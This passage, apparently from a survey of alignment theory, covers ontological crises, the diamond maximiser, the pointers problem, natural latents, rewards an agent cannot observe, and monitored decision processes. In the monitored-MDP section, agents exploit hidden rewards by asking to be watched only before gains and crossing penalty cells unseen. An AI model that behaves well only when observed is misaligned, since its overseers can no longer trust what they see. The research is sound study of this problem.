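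U₁(s₁) = Σ φ(s₀ | s₁) · U₀(s₀), summed over the old states s₀.

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the names of the states make no difference. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should pair off their states, and if the structures are nearly the same, it should nearly do so. To find such a map, he also looks for a map ψ from the old states to the new ones. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.) With good maps, either model can stand in for the other. For example, one can predict the effect of an action by translating a new state into old ones with φ, applying the action in the old model and translating the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two maps minimise

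Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all starting states. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, the divergence is Σ p · log(p/q). It is zero if p and q are the same and large if q gives a low probability to something that p makes likely.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best result of ten runs appears below, with the utilities for his goal and for another goal, the old third square, added for comparison:

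| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal changes from a yes-or-no test to a graded one, because the new third square counts as half a success.

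The maps fit less well in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent steps right from new square 3 to new square 4. To predict this with the old model, φ first translates new square 3 into old squares 2 and 3, with probability about one half each. A step right then leads to old squares 3 and 4. Since ψ maps old square 3 to new square 4 with probability 0.715, the predicted probability of reaching new square 4 is only 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.36, and this step adds ln(1/0.36) ≈ 1.02 to the divergence. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original state. This is true at the ends of the corridor, but translating new square 3 into the old model and back recovers it with a probability of only 0.276.

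He describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to finite models, it would take too much computation for large ones, and his search often found maps that were not the best available. He leaves open how to handle new sensors, continuous states or time steps of a different length. He also suggests replacing the separate models with a single large one in which the programmer assigns utilities to only some states. The agent would then have to generalise from those states to the others, which is close to learning a goal classifier from examples.

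Ignoring the names of states also creates a problem that de Blanc doesn't discuss. Suppose both models contain a coin in a sealed box, which the agent can neither see nor turn over. A map that takes heads to heads preserves every prediction and gets a perfect score, but so does one that swaps heads and tails. An agent that wanted the coin to be heads could therefore end up wanting it to be tails.

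### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, considers an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems to have an exact definition, in which the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Designers who can't specify even this goal are unlikely to succeed with more complicated ones.

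AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and output predicted observations and rewards. We know what the outputs mean because they have to match the observations and rewards the agent receives, but we don't know what the rest of the program means. A program that predicts well probably represents the world somehow, but AIXI doesn't restrict the format, so there is no general rule for reading a quantity such as the number of diamonds from the program.

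In an extreme example from Arbital, the program simulates a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves and tries to predict AIXI's next observation. To count the real diamonds, a utility function would have to find this civilisation inside the program and decode its beliefs about diamonds. AIXI can therefore maximise the number of diamond pictures it sees, but not the number of diamonds that exist. Hibbard's agent could do better because its designers could refer to variables in its model.

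The obvious remedy is to require every hypothesis to use the same format. In a variant that Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, every hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms, as physicists imagined them before they knew about nuclei. Each atom is a record containing its atomic number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the carbon records whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms. Arbital also assumes that the agent knows how the atoms around its camera produce images, and that nothing can damage its computer.

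Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses can represent our universe directly, but they can represent a computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the evidence is that an enormous computer of this kind controls the agent's camera. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds we know are only data in the simulation, and the agent tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. According to Arbital, it is unclear what the agent would do.

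AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis, because its ontology cannot change. Allowing quantum hypotheses would not alone fix the agent. Suppose it gives quantum universes a total probability of 0.999, but they contain no classical carbon atoms for its utility function to count, so the function has the same value c in all of them. When the agent compares the expected utilities of two plans, the term 0.999c cancels. Only the hypotheses with the remaining 0.001 probability affect its choice, so it acts as if it had ruled out quantum universes.

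Designers want the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that no candidate formula for it exists. De Blanc's method is arguably a candidate for small finite models, but applying it here would require a map from every quantum state of the universe to arrangements of classical atoms.

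### Physics, representation and borderline cases

The designers of a diamond maximiser could lack three different kinds of knowledge:

- They may not know the physics. A carbon nucleus contains protons, protons contain quarks, and quarks might consist of something that nobody has discovered. People have known about quantum fields for only about a century, so Arbital advises against relying on the current account being final.
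- They may know exactly what a diamond is but not how the agent's model represents one. This can happen without any discovery in physics, for example when the agent finds a more efficient way to store what it knows. Arbital expects this difficulty to appear much sooner than new physics.
- They may know the physics and be able to read the model, but have a concept that doesn't settle every case. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 and forms the same kinds of bonds. Someone who knew only about atoms would never have decided whether carbon-14 counts.

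More knowledge of physics, or of the agent's internal workings, would solve the problems of unknown physics and unknown representation, but the borderline cases require a value judgement. Arbital compares the question about carbon-14 to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We could know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the chimpanzee.

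De Blanc's method would settle the carbon-14 question without human input. Because the two kinds of carbon behave almost identically in chemical reactions, φ would probably map both to the old state "carbon", and the agent would make diamonds from either. That may be the right result, but it is based on similar behaviour, not on what the designers want. Arbital suggests transferring the goal to clear cases such as carbon-12 first and asking the programmers about the rest. However, the agent must then recognise its programmers in the new model, which raises the same problem if its old model described them as made of classical atoms.

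*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) discusses two further cases. In one, the setting changes what a concept means, although the model becomes no more detailed. For example, a pointing finger may be harmless in one culture and insulting in another. In the other, the agent discovers that the object of its goal does not exist, as when someone asks it to find their sister but has no sister.

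### The pointers problem

The agents described so far had goals defined in terms of their own old models, but when a goal comes from a person, the old model is the person's. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) represents the person as an expected utility maximiser whose utility function takes latent variables as input. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. The problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another agent's model, to correspond to these latent variables, and to determine which ones do, if any.

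This is difficult because two plausible claims about human values seem to conflict. People care about how things really are, so someone who wants others to be happy doesn't merely want to believe that they are. Yet the input to their values can't be a complete physical state of the world, since people had values long before they knew about quantum fields. The input consists of high-level things, some of which may not exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

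An AI system trying to help such a person faces a dilemma. If it uses the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, or the model may be unable to represent the system's plans. For example, a premodern person's model could not represent genetic engineering. If the system uses its own model, the variables the person cares about may be undefined.

The pointers problem differs from de Blanc's in three ways. His agent has both models in full, as matrices, while an AI system sees only what a person does and says and has to infer the person's model along with their values. His two models share the same actions and sensors, but a person's and an AI system's differ. Finally, φ always produces an answer, whereas a solution to the pointers problem has to allow for the answer that there are no ghosts. If every state of the old model specified whether the ghosts were happy, φ would map each new state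 to some mixture of happy and unhappy ghosts, and the agent would try to increase the share of happy ones.

The ghosts in Wentworth's example have no counterpart in reality, but trees plausibly do. Trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like. An alien with a very different model could notice the same pattern. Wentworth therefore hopes for a test of whether a latent variable corresponds to anything and, if so, to what.

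Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) considers a case that is neither clearly real, like trees, nor clearly unreal, like ghosts. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists regard it as a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system has a detailed model of the symptoms but no variable for depression. Wentworth would look for the best translation between people's model and the system's. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should fail gracefully rather than use the best one available.

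His own proposal starts from the person's model. The person should have reason to believe that the system's estimate of depression tracks the true amount of depression. Tracking the person's estimate isn't enough, because the system could achieve that by deceiving them. People already defer to others this way. You might trust a psychiatrist with a distinguished research record to judge how depressed someone is better than you could, even if you can't follow their theory.

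Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which people explain most of their morality, including honesty and not killing relatives, as a way to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep their values and drop the explanation, drop every value they had explained this way, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. An AI system could perhaps predict which they would do, but they might not trust their first reaction and might want help thinking it through. As with carbon-14, no map between the models can settle the question, so they have to use their own judgement.

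### Learning the goal again

An agent could keep the labelled examples and learn a new classifier whenever its model changes. A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the agent can relearn what a programmer is under a new physical theory, using the same mechanism by which it first learned. The commenter thinks the diamond example makes the problem look stranger than it is, because such a simple goal tempts people to write the world model by hand. To relearn, the agent must have stored the original observations and actions. It then infers which state of the new model each example corresponds to, without needing a map from the old states.

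In de Blanc's corridor, this works well for the goal of standing at the right end. Every successful example contains an observation of that end, so the agent infers that the goal is square 5 in the new model. The old third square is harder because all the middle squares look alike, so the agent has to count its steps. If some successful examples begin at the left end and take two steps right, while others begin at the right end and take one step left, people who believed in four squares would label all of them "third square". In the new model, these examples end at squares 3 and 4, and a classifier that fits the labels has to accept both. De Blanc's map gives these squares the values 0.496 and 1. People may have meant "two steps from the left end" or "next to the right end", and neither method determines which.

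Relearning a goal from old labelled examples can handle new physics or a new representation if the examples still identify the right things. It doesn't settle borderline cases, since examples of ordinary diamonds leave open whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. It also doesn't rule out the hypothesis that a success is whatever people labelled as one, which fits the old labels as well as it did before.

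### Models that people can read

Arbital's main suggestion is to restrict the agent to models whose contents people know how to find, but that can still represent any computable world. One example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents the world as variables that influence one another from one time step to the next. The phrase "the cause of these pictures of diamonds" has a meaning in such a model, but not in AIXI's programs.

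Designers could also search the model for whatever fits a description. A carbon-12 atom, for example, contains six each of three kinds of particle, and in diamond it is bonded to four atoms like itself. A program could search for this pattern again each time the model changes, whatever the model calls its parts. This description excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, even if the designers never considered whether carbon-14 should count.

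AIXI-atomic illustrates how a readable format can fail. People could read every one of its models, but the best one contained a computer that ran a quite different model, in a format nobody had chosen. A Bayesian network could end up in the same position if the simplest way to fit the evidence were to simulate some other program. The format has to be one in which the simplest accurate model represents diamonds directly, and designers would have to choose it before they knew what the agent was going to discover. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which a later section describes, is another framework in which utility can depend on latent variables.)

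A realistic agent would also model the world at several levels of detail. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal refers to diamonds at the higher level, as a kind of stone, its theory of atoms can change without affecting the goal. Arbital reports that nobody had yet worked out how to assign probabilities to models with several levels, even assuming unlimited computing power. It proposes starting with two levels, where the agent fills in the lower one only as needed.

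Attaching the goal to a higher level assumes that this level stays the same, but an agent may revise its everyday categories too. The levels can also conflict. A hard, clear crystal with the wrong atomic structure might count as a diamond at one level but not at the other. Designers would like to know which high-level concepts another model must contain in some form.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when this is guaranteed. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same environment with latent variables Λ_A and Λ_B respectively. Alice and Bob stand for the old and new models in an ontological crisis, and for the person and the AI system in the pointers problem. If Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, then any goal that depends on Λ_A is also a function of Λ_B, so Bob can evaluate it.

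The theorem concerns two parts of the environment, X₁ and X₂, and uses three conditions:

- Agreement: both models assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation: given the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent variable accounts for everything they have in common. This must hold for both Λ_A and Λ_B.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone.

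A latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that, given agreement and mediation, Λ_A is a function of Λ_B for every Λ_B that Bob might use if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy.

If redundancy holds, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) = Λ_A. For any fixed value of Λ_B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. They are also always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if they are constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows just one value of Λ_A. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. The guarantee then requires Λ_A to be a function of X₁, and the same argument applies to X₂.

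Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, which helps de Blanc's agent, whose goal is to control it. However, Alice and Bob have to agree about X₁ and X₂, and the positions of classical atoms are not variables in a quantum model. For X₁ and X₂, the agent would need quantities that both models predict, such as the readings of two thermometers.

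The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors as entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent variable Λ_B satisfies mediation with error ε_med, and Alice's latent variable Λ_A satisfies redundancy with error ε_red, the remaining uncertainty about Λ_A given Λ_B is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

The paper's example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses it in two batches of 1,000. Λ_A is whether most tosses in the first batch were heads, and Λ_B is the bias. The first batch determines Λ_A exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the mediation error is zero. The bias therefore determines Λ_A to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half.

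As with learned classifiers, a small average error may not be enough when an agent searches for the best plan. Suppose the translation from Λ_B to a yes-or-no variable Λ_A is perfect except in one situation in 10,000, where it is no better than a coin toss. The average error is only 0.0001 bits, but the search could still favour plans that lead to that situation. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* similarly warns that near-zero entropy may not imply that one variable determines another in other senses.

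Redundancy also excludes many goals people have. Since X₁ alone determines a natural latent, two situations with the same X₁ must have the same latent value. If X₁ is a camera image and X₂ is the reading of a scale, no natural latent over them can distinguish a sandwich from a picture of one with a rock of the right weight behind it. Wentworth stresses in *The Pointers Problem* that people care about differences between things that look the same, such as a real smile and a fixed grin. A guarantee for such a goal would require an X₁ and an X₂ that each reveal the difference.

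The diamond maximiser's goal only partly qualifies as a natural latent. A small piece of a stone is enough to show that the stone is a diamond, and given that fact, the details of separate pieces may be roughly independent, so "this stone is a diamond" could be a natural latent over the pieces. The total amount of diamond in the universe is not a natural latent, because no single piece determines it, so designers would have to add up the stones. If X₁ and X₂ contain only chemical facts that are the same for both kinds of carbon, a carbon-14 diamond has the same latent value as an ordinary one. The concept's boundary therefore stays the same, and people still have to decide whether they want that boundary now that they know about neutrons.

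Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we know some quantity that each determines on its own. Whether one exists can also depend on how we divide the environment into variables. A single roll of a biased die reveals little about the bias, but 500 rolls give a good estimate. The bias is therefore approximately a natural latent over the first and second halves of 1,000 rolls, but not over individual rolls. Alice and Bob have to agree on such a division before the theorem applies.

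Wentworth and Lorell previously used a weaker form of redundancy, in which X₂ adds nothing to what X₁ reveals about the latent variable, even if X₁ doesn't determine it. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates this with temperature, a mirror that may be foggy and skin that may have goose pimples. Suppose both signs appear over almost exactly the same range of temperatures. After you look at the mirror, looking at your skin adds almost no information about the temperature, but you still don't know what the temperature is. Either sign does determine a coarser variable, which is whether the temperature is in that range.

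The 2025 post contained a proof that a latent variable of the weaker kind can always be replaced with one of the stronger kind, with a comparable error, but one step was invalid. In August 2026, Lorell completed a new proof with the help of language models and checked it in the proof language Lean. The new proof shows that the new error is at most a constant times the old one. The constant was 1,771 at first, and others soon reduced it to 96. With the original constant, an error of 0.001 bits could grow to almost 1.8 bits, more than a yes-or-no variable can contain, while with 96 it could grow to at most 0.096 bits. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the best possible constant is close to 2. The theorem about Alice and Bob uses the stronger definition from the start, so the failed proof didn't affect it.

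It is less clear how many human concepts are natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn words from a handful of examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. Both observations suggest that different minds often arrive at the same concepts, but neither establishes that a particular concept meets the conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) says that the literature has too few suitable examples and relies on loose arguments to connect the mathematics to them. To test whether "sandwich" qualifies, for instance, someone would have to choose X₁ and X₂ and estimate the mediation and redundancy errors.

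## Goals about things the agent cannot observe

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) contrasts two kinds of goals about things an agent does not observe. In the first example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone's life in Africa. She will probably never see the result, even if the donation works, but she could test for it, for example by travelling to the region and asking who fell ill. In the second, she cares about the Flying Spaghetti Monster, whose condition has no effect on how the world behaves, so no test could tell her anything about it. An agent can learn to pursue the first kind of goal under certain conditions, but not the second.

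### A reward that no test reveals

Kosoy's Example 1 has three world states, s₀, s₋ and s₊, with rewards 1/2, 0 and 1. The agent starts in s₀ and takes action a₊ or a₋ at every step. It knows these rewards, but all three states produce the same observation, and it doesn't know which of two hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | a₊ leads to | a₋ leads to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₊ | s₊ (reward 1) | s₋ (reward 0) | Always a₊ |
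| T₋ | s₋ (reward 0) | s₊ (reward 1) | Always a₋ |

No mistake is permanent, since the agent can reach s₊ on the next step by switching actions. But it cannot find out that it should switch, because both hypotheses predict the same observations for every policy, so their probabilities never change.

If each hypothesis has probability 1/2, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 at every step. With discount factor γ, the total is 1/2 · 1/(1 − γ). An agent that knew the true hypothesis would get 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step, for a total of 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

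γ / (2(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.99, the totals are 50 and 99.5, so ignorance reduces the total by 49.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns this into an average loss of 0.495 per step. As γ approaches 1, this average loss approaches 1/2, whereas in a learnable problem it approaches zero because the agent has more time to use what it learns.

An uneven prior gives the agent a reason to prefer one action. If T₊ has probability 0.7, the agent should always take a₊, which yields an expected 0.7 per step. However, if T₋ is true, it will get nothing after the first step and never find out.

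### Expected reward and regret

One could try to remove the difficulty by replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, given the observation history h:

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h].

The agent can calculate ER from its prior and its own history, so this reward is not hidden from it. For any policy, the expected total of ER equals the expected total of R, because averaging the expected values over all histories gives the original average. An agent that only wants to maximise expected utility under its prior can therefore use ER instead of R. Alice does something similar when she donates because she believes the donation will probably help.

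But this replacement does not preserve regret. Bayesian regret is how much worse the agent does than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start, averaged over the prior. In Example 1, ER is 1/2 after every history. A reference agent that knows T₊ is true gains nothing, because ER is still calculated as if the agent didn't know this. The regret measured with ER is therefore 0, while the true regret is 49.5. So a proof that an agent has low regret for ER doesn't show that it learns to do well on the real goal.

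### Instrumental states

Example 1 is unlearnable because s₋ and s₊ have different rewards but the same observable consequences. Kosoy therefore assigns rewards to *instrumental states*. An instrumental state μ gives the probability of each next observation after every possible sequence of further actions and observations. Two instrumental states differ only if some policy would make some observations more likely in one than in the other.

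Each state of a POMDP corresponds to one instrumental state, and several states can share the same one. In Example 1 all three states share one, so they must have the same reward. The real sandwich and the printed picture have different instrumental states, because the robot could tell them apart by moving its camera to the side. A delusion box that simulated a sandwich perfectly and could never be switched off by the robot would share its instrumental state with a real sandwich. Rewards on instrumental states therefore give no protection against such a box, though they can penalise one the robot can switch off.

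These rewards also remain defined when the agent changes its world model. Any model that predicts observations determines an instrumental state for each of its states, so the agent doesn't need a map like de Blanc's between models. The designers still have to write the reward in this form. If they start with a function on the states of one model, they have to extend it to all other instrumental states, and Kosoy leaves open how to do this. One of her suggestions is to choose the extension with the shortest description.

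An instrumental reward function is a continuous function R of instrumental states that satisfies

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν).

Continuity means the probabilities for the first n steps almost determine the reward if n is large enough. The equation makes the reward of a mixture of two states the average of their rewards. Without the equation, the reward could again depend on something untestable, since no experiment can distinguish a mixture from a gamble between the two states.

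This rules out some goals that look testable. Suppose there are two drawers, each with or without a sandwich, and opening one destroys the contents of the other. Consider two gambles:

- Both drawers are full or both are empty, with equal probability.
- Only the left drawer is full or only the right one is, with equal probability.

Whichever drawer the robot opens, it finds a sandwich half the time in either gamble. The two mixtures are thus the same instrumental state, and R must satisfy

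R(both) + R(neither) = R(left) + R(right).

The goal "both drawers are full" has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0, which violate the equation. The fraction of full drawers has the values 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which satisfy it. So a robot could have the goal of filling as many drawers as possible, but not a goal that is achieved only when both are full.

### Rewards as experiments

Kosoy's second definition starts from an experiment. A terminable policy π is one that can also choose to stop, and in every environment it does so eventually with probability 1. When it stops, a bounded function r converts the record h of its actions and observations into a number. The reward of μ is the average result:

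R(μ) = E[r(h)], where h is the record of running π from μ.

She proves in Theorem 1 that the two definitions agree. Every experiment of this kind defines an instrumental reward function. Conversely, every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 equals the expected result of some experiment that ends. That is, for each such function there is a terminable policy π and a function r, with values between −2 and 2, for which the equation holds.

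To estimate the fraction of drawers that are full, the robot can toss a coin to choose one of the two drawers, open it, and record 1 if it finds a sandwich and 0 if it doesn't. The average result is 1 if both drawers are full, 1/2 if one is, and 0 if neither is. A single run can mislead because it never gives 1/2. The result also describes the state before the experiment, and the experiment may destroy what it measures.

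Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips and has a closed box containing scrap metal. Levers on the outside control mechanical arms that can shape the metal, and sounds from inside give only hints of what is happening. Mice run around the box and disrupt its contents. Clippy can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the arms move wildly and ruins whatever they have made. It must therefore keep the shutter closed most of the time if it wants paperclips to exist most of the time. It can open the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, then use those levers with the shutter closed. An agent that wanted to *see* paperclips would keep opening the shutter and destroying them.

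Kosoy also considers "semi-instrumental" rewards, which depend on the observation history as well as the instrumental state. The agent can estimate these rewards only if it remembers its history. Without further assumptions, the triviality objection also applies to them, since any policy is optimal for some reward of this kind.

### What the regret bound depends on

Even if some experiment can estimate a reward, the agent may not be able to learn to maximise it without losing too much reward along the way. Kosoy proves a regret bound for a setting in which the agent sees the state but doesn't know how the reward depends on it. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold but doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver, so it has to experiment.

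The algorithm repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Between these episodes it runs the experiment that estimates the reward. As γ approaches 1, the average regret per step is at most a constant times

∛( (τ + t_est)(D_MB + 1)(D_RVO + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ).

The symbols stand for the following:

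- τ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. It must be finite, which excludes traps, meaning mistakes that the agent can never undo.
- t_est is the longest time that the experiment takes on average.
- D_MB and D_RVO are two measures of the complexity of the set of reward functions that the agent considers possible.

The bound approaches zero slowly as γ approaches 1. If we ignore the logarithm, the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) must be eight times as long to halve the bound. When the agent sees its reward directly, Kosoy's corresponding bound shrinks with the square root of 1 − γ, so a horizon four times as long is enough to halve it. The formula also omits a smaller term that depends on the complexity of the possible transitions, which she warns may be large in realistic models. She postponed the case of hidden states, so the theorem covers the gold and silver balls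 but not Clippy's box.

### Goals that outlast the agent

People seem to care about things they could never check. A parent who writes a will cares what happens to their children after the parent dies. Kosoy raises this problem for her own theory, using the example of a bodyguard robot. Assassins shoot at the person it protects, and the robot can save that person only by blocking the bullets with its body, which will destroy it. Blocking them may well be the right thing to do, but the definitions above assume that observations continue forever.

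The simplest extension adds a special observation that the agent receives at every step after its death and never before. Death is then a single instrumental state with a fixed reward, which we can call d. Suppose that the robot's goal has value 1 if the person survives and 0 otherwise:

| Action | Robot | Probability that the person survives | Value to the designers | Value to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
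| Block the bullets | Destroyed | 0.9 | 0.9 | d |
| Run away | Intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy itself elsewhere | Destroyed | 0 | 0 | d |

No choice of d works. If d is positive, the robot is as willing to destroy itself for nothing as to save the person, and if d is zero, it has no reason to block the bullets.

Kosoy discusses three other options. In the first, the agent models itself as a "ghost" after death, which still observes the world but can't affect it. An agent connected to a camera might arrive at this model because the simplest way to predict the video is to assume that the video continues after the agent shuts down. Different deaths could then have different rewards. She considers this option very fragile and unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

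The second option is to give up learnability. The agent maximises expected utility under its prior, and its model contains many "dead" states that produce the same observation but have different rewards. The robot can then block the bullets because it predicts that the person will survive. As in Example 1, no later evidence can correct the robot's beliefs about these states, and there is no regret bound. Exact maximisation under a prior is also computationally intractable.

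The third option is Delegative Reinforcement Learning, in which the agent can leave decisions to an external advisor to avoid traps the advisor knows about. Rewards for living states would have to be instrumental, and there would have to be a safe experiment to estimate them, but rewards for dead states could be anything. Kosoy expected that one could prove a regret bound here but had not done so. If the advisor's behaviour favoured shutting the agent down, the agent would help shut itself down.

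She also speculates that people who sacrifice themselves follow this kind of advice from their society about states in which they no longer exist. This could explain why individuals sacrifice themselves, but not why humanity as a whole would, because it would have nobody left to advise it.

The second and third options suggest that a goal can guide an agent's decisions even if the agent can never test whether it has met the goal. But the agent loses the ability to correct itself, so the quality of its decisions depends on its prior or its advisor.

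### Utility when the history ends

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies histories that may end for the theoretical agent AIXI. Some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove all such programs. The probabilities such a program gives to the next observation can add up to less than 1. If it gives probability 0.6 to an image with a sandwich and 0.3 to one without, the remaining 0.1 is the *semimeasure loss*.

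One interpretation treats this 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for an agent that maximises its total reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter allow any continuous utility function on finite and infinite histories. The bodyguard's designers could then give a high value to a history that ends with the robot in the path of the bullets, and a low value to one that ends with it jumping off a roof. The value can depend only on what happened up to the robot's death, so the designers have to estimate in advance how likely each kind of ending is to save the person.

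The other interpretation treats the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility, a calculation known as a Choquet integral. A history that breaks off is worth as much as its worst continuation. In the worst continuation of the bodyguard's history, the person dies anyway, so under this rule the sacrifice has no value.

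An example by Wyeth and Hutter shows how much the choice can matter. At each step the agent chooses action 1 or 2 and gets a reward equal to that number, but action 2 ends the history with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Under the death interpretation, always choosing 1 is worth 1, and always choosing 2 is worth

2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe action is better. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. This adds 2/3, so always choosing 2 is now worth 4/3 and is the better policy. If 0 is a possible reward and no rewards are negative, the two interpretations agree.

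The zero point of the reward scale also matters under the death interpretation. Subtracting 3 from every reward would not change the agent's preferences if the history could not end. Here it makes action 1 worth −2 in total and action 2 worth −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which may kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss matches an actual chance of death, and they say that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The worst-case value does have a technical advantage, because under mild conditions a program can approximate it ever more closely from below. Wyeth and Hutter also require continuity, which excludes goals with no best policy. For example, suppose an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so no policy is optimal.

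### Monitored decision processes

A household robot faces a less extreme version of the problem when its owner goes out. If it spills water while nobody is watching, it gets no negative feedback, but the spill is still bad. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding to the environment a second process, the *monitor*, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the environment produces a reward rᵉ, and the agent sees either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning the reward is hidden. The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ and the monitor's reward rᵐ, whether or not it sees rᵉ. Unlike in Example 1, the agent always sees the state.

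The agent must not treat ⊥, which marks a reward it did not see, as zero. In one example, the agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees a reward only if it asks. Asking carries no penalty. A round trip between B and C brings +1 and −1, a total of 0. A round trip between A and B brings +2 and −10, a total of −8. If ⊥ counts as 0, the agent can ask before the +2 and not before the −10. The second trip then appears to total 2, so the agent chooses it.

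Parisi and colleagues compared five versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. The agent crosses a nine-cell grid to reach a goal with reward 1, and loses 0.2 for each step it is monitored. In the second task some cells have a reward of −10, and in the third the agent must also use a button to switch the monitor on and off.

| Treatment of hidden rewards | Simple grid | With penalty cells | With penalties and button |
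|---|---|---|---|
| Count ⊥ as 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Skip the update | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Separate values for rᵉ and rᵐ, maximise the sum | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Separate values, choose for rᵉ first | Optimal | Optimal | Fails |
| Fill in the reward from a learned model | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |

The first version walks over the penalty cells without asking for monitoring. The second keeps giving up reward to be monitored, because it never learns the value of acting without monitoring. The last version stores the average reward it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the reward is hidden. Parisi and colleagues prove that this version converges to an optimal policy if the agent can get from any state to any other, can see each environment reward in at least some circumstances, and never receives a false reward.

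Finding the circumstances in which rewards are observable can be difficult. Agents often explore by assuming that anything untried is good. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this fails. The agent can see the rewards for a small and a large coin only after pressing a button. Until then both look equally good, so an optimistic agent takes the small coin, which is nearer, and never learns that the large one is worth more.

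### Rewards that stay hidden

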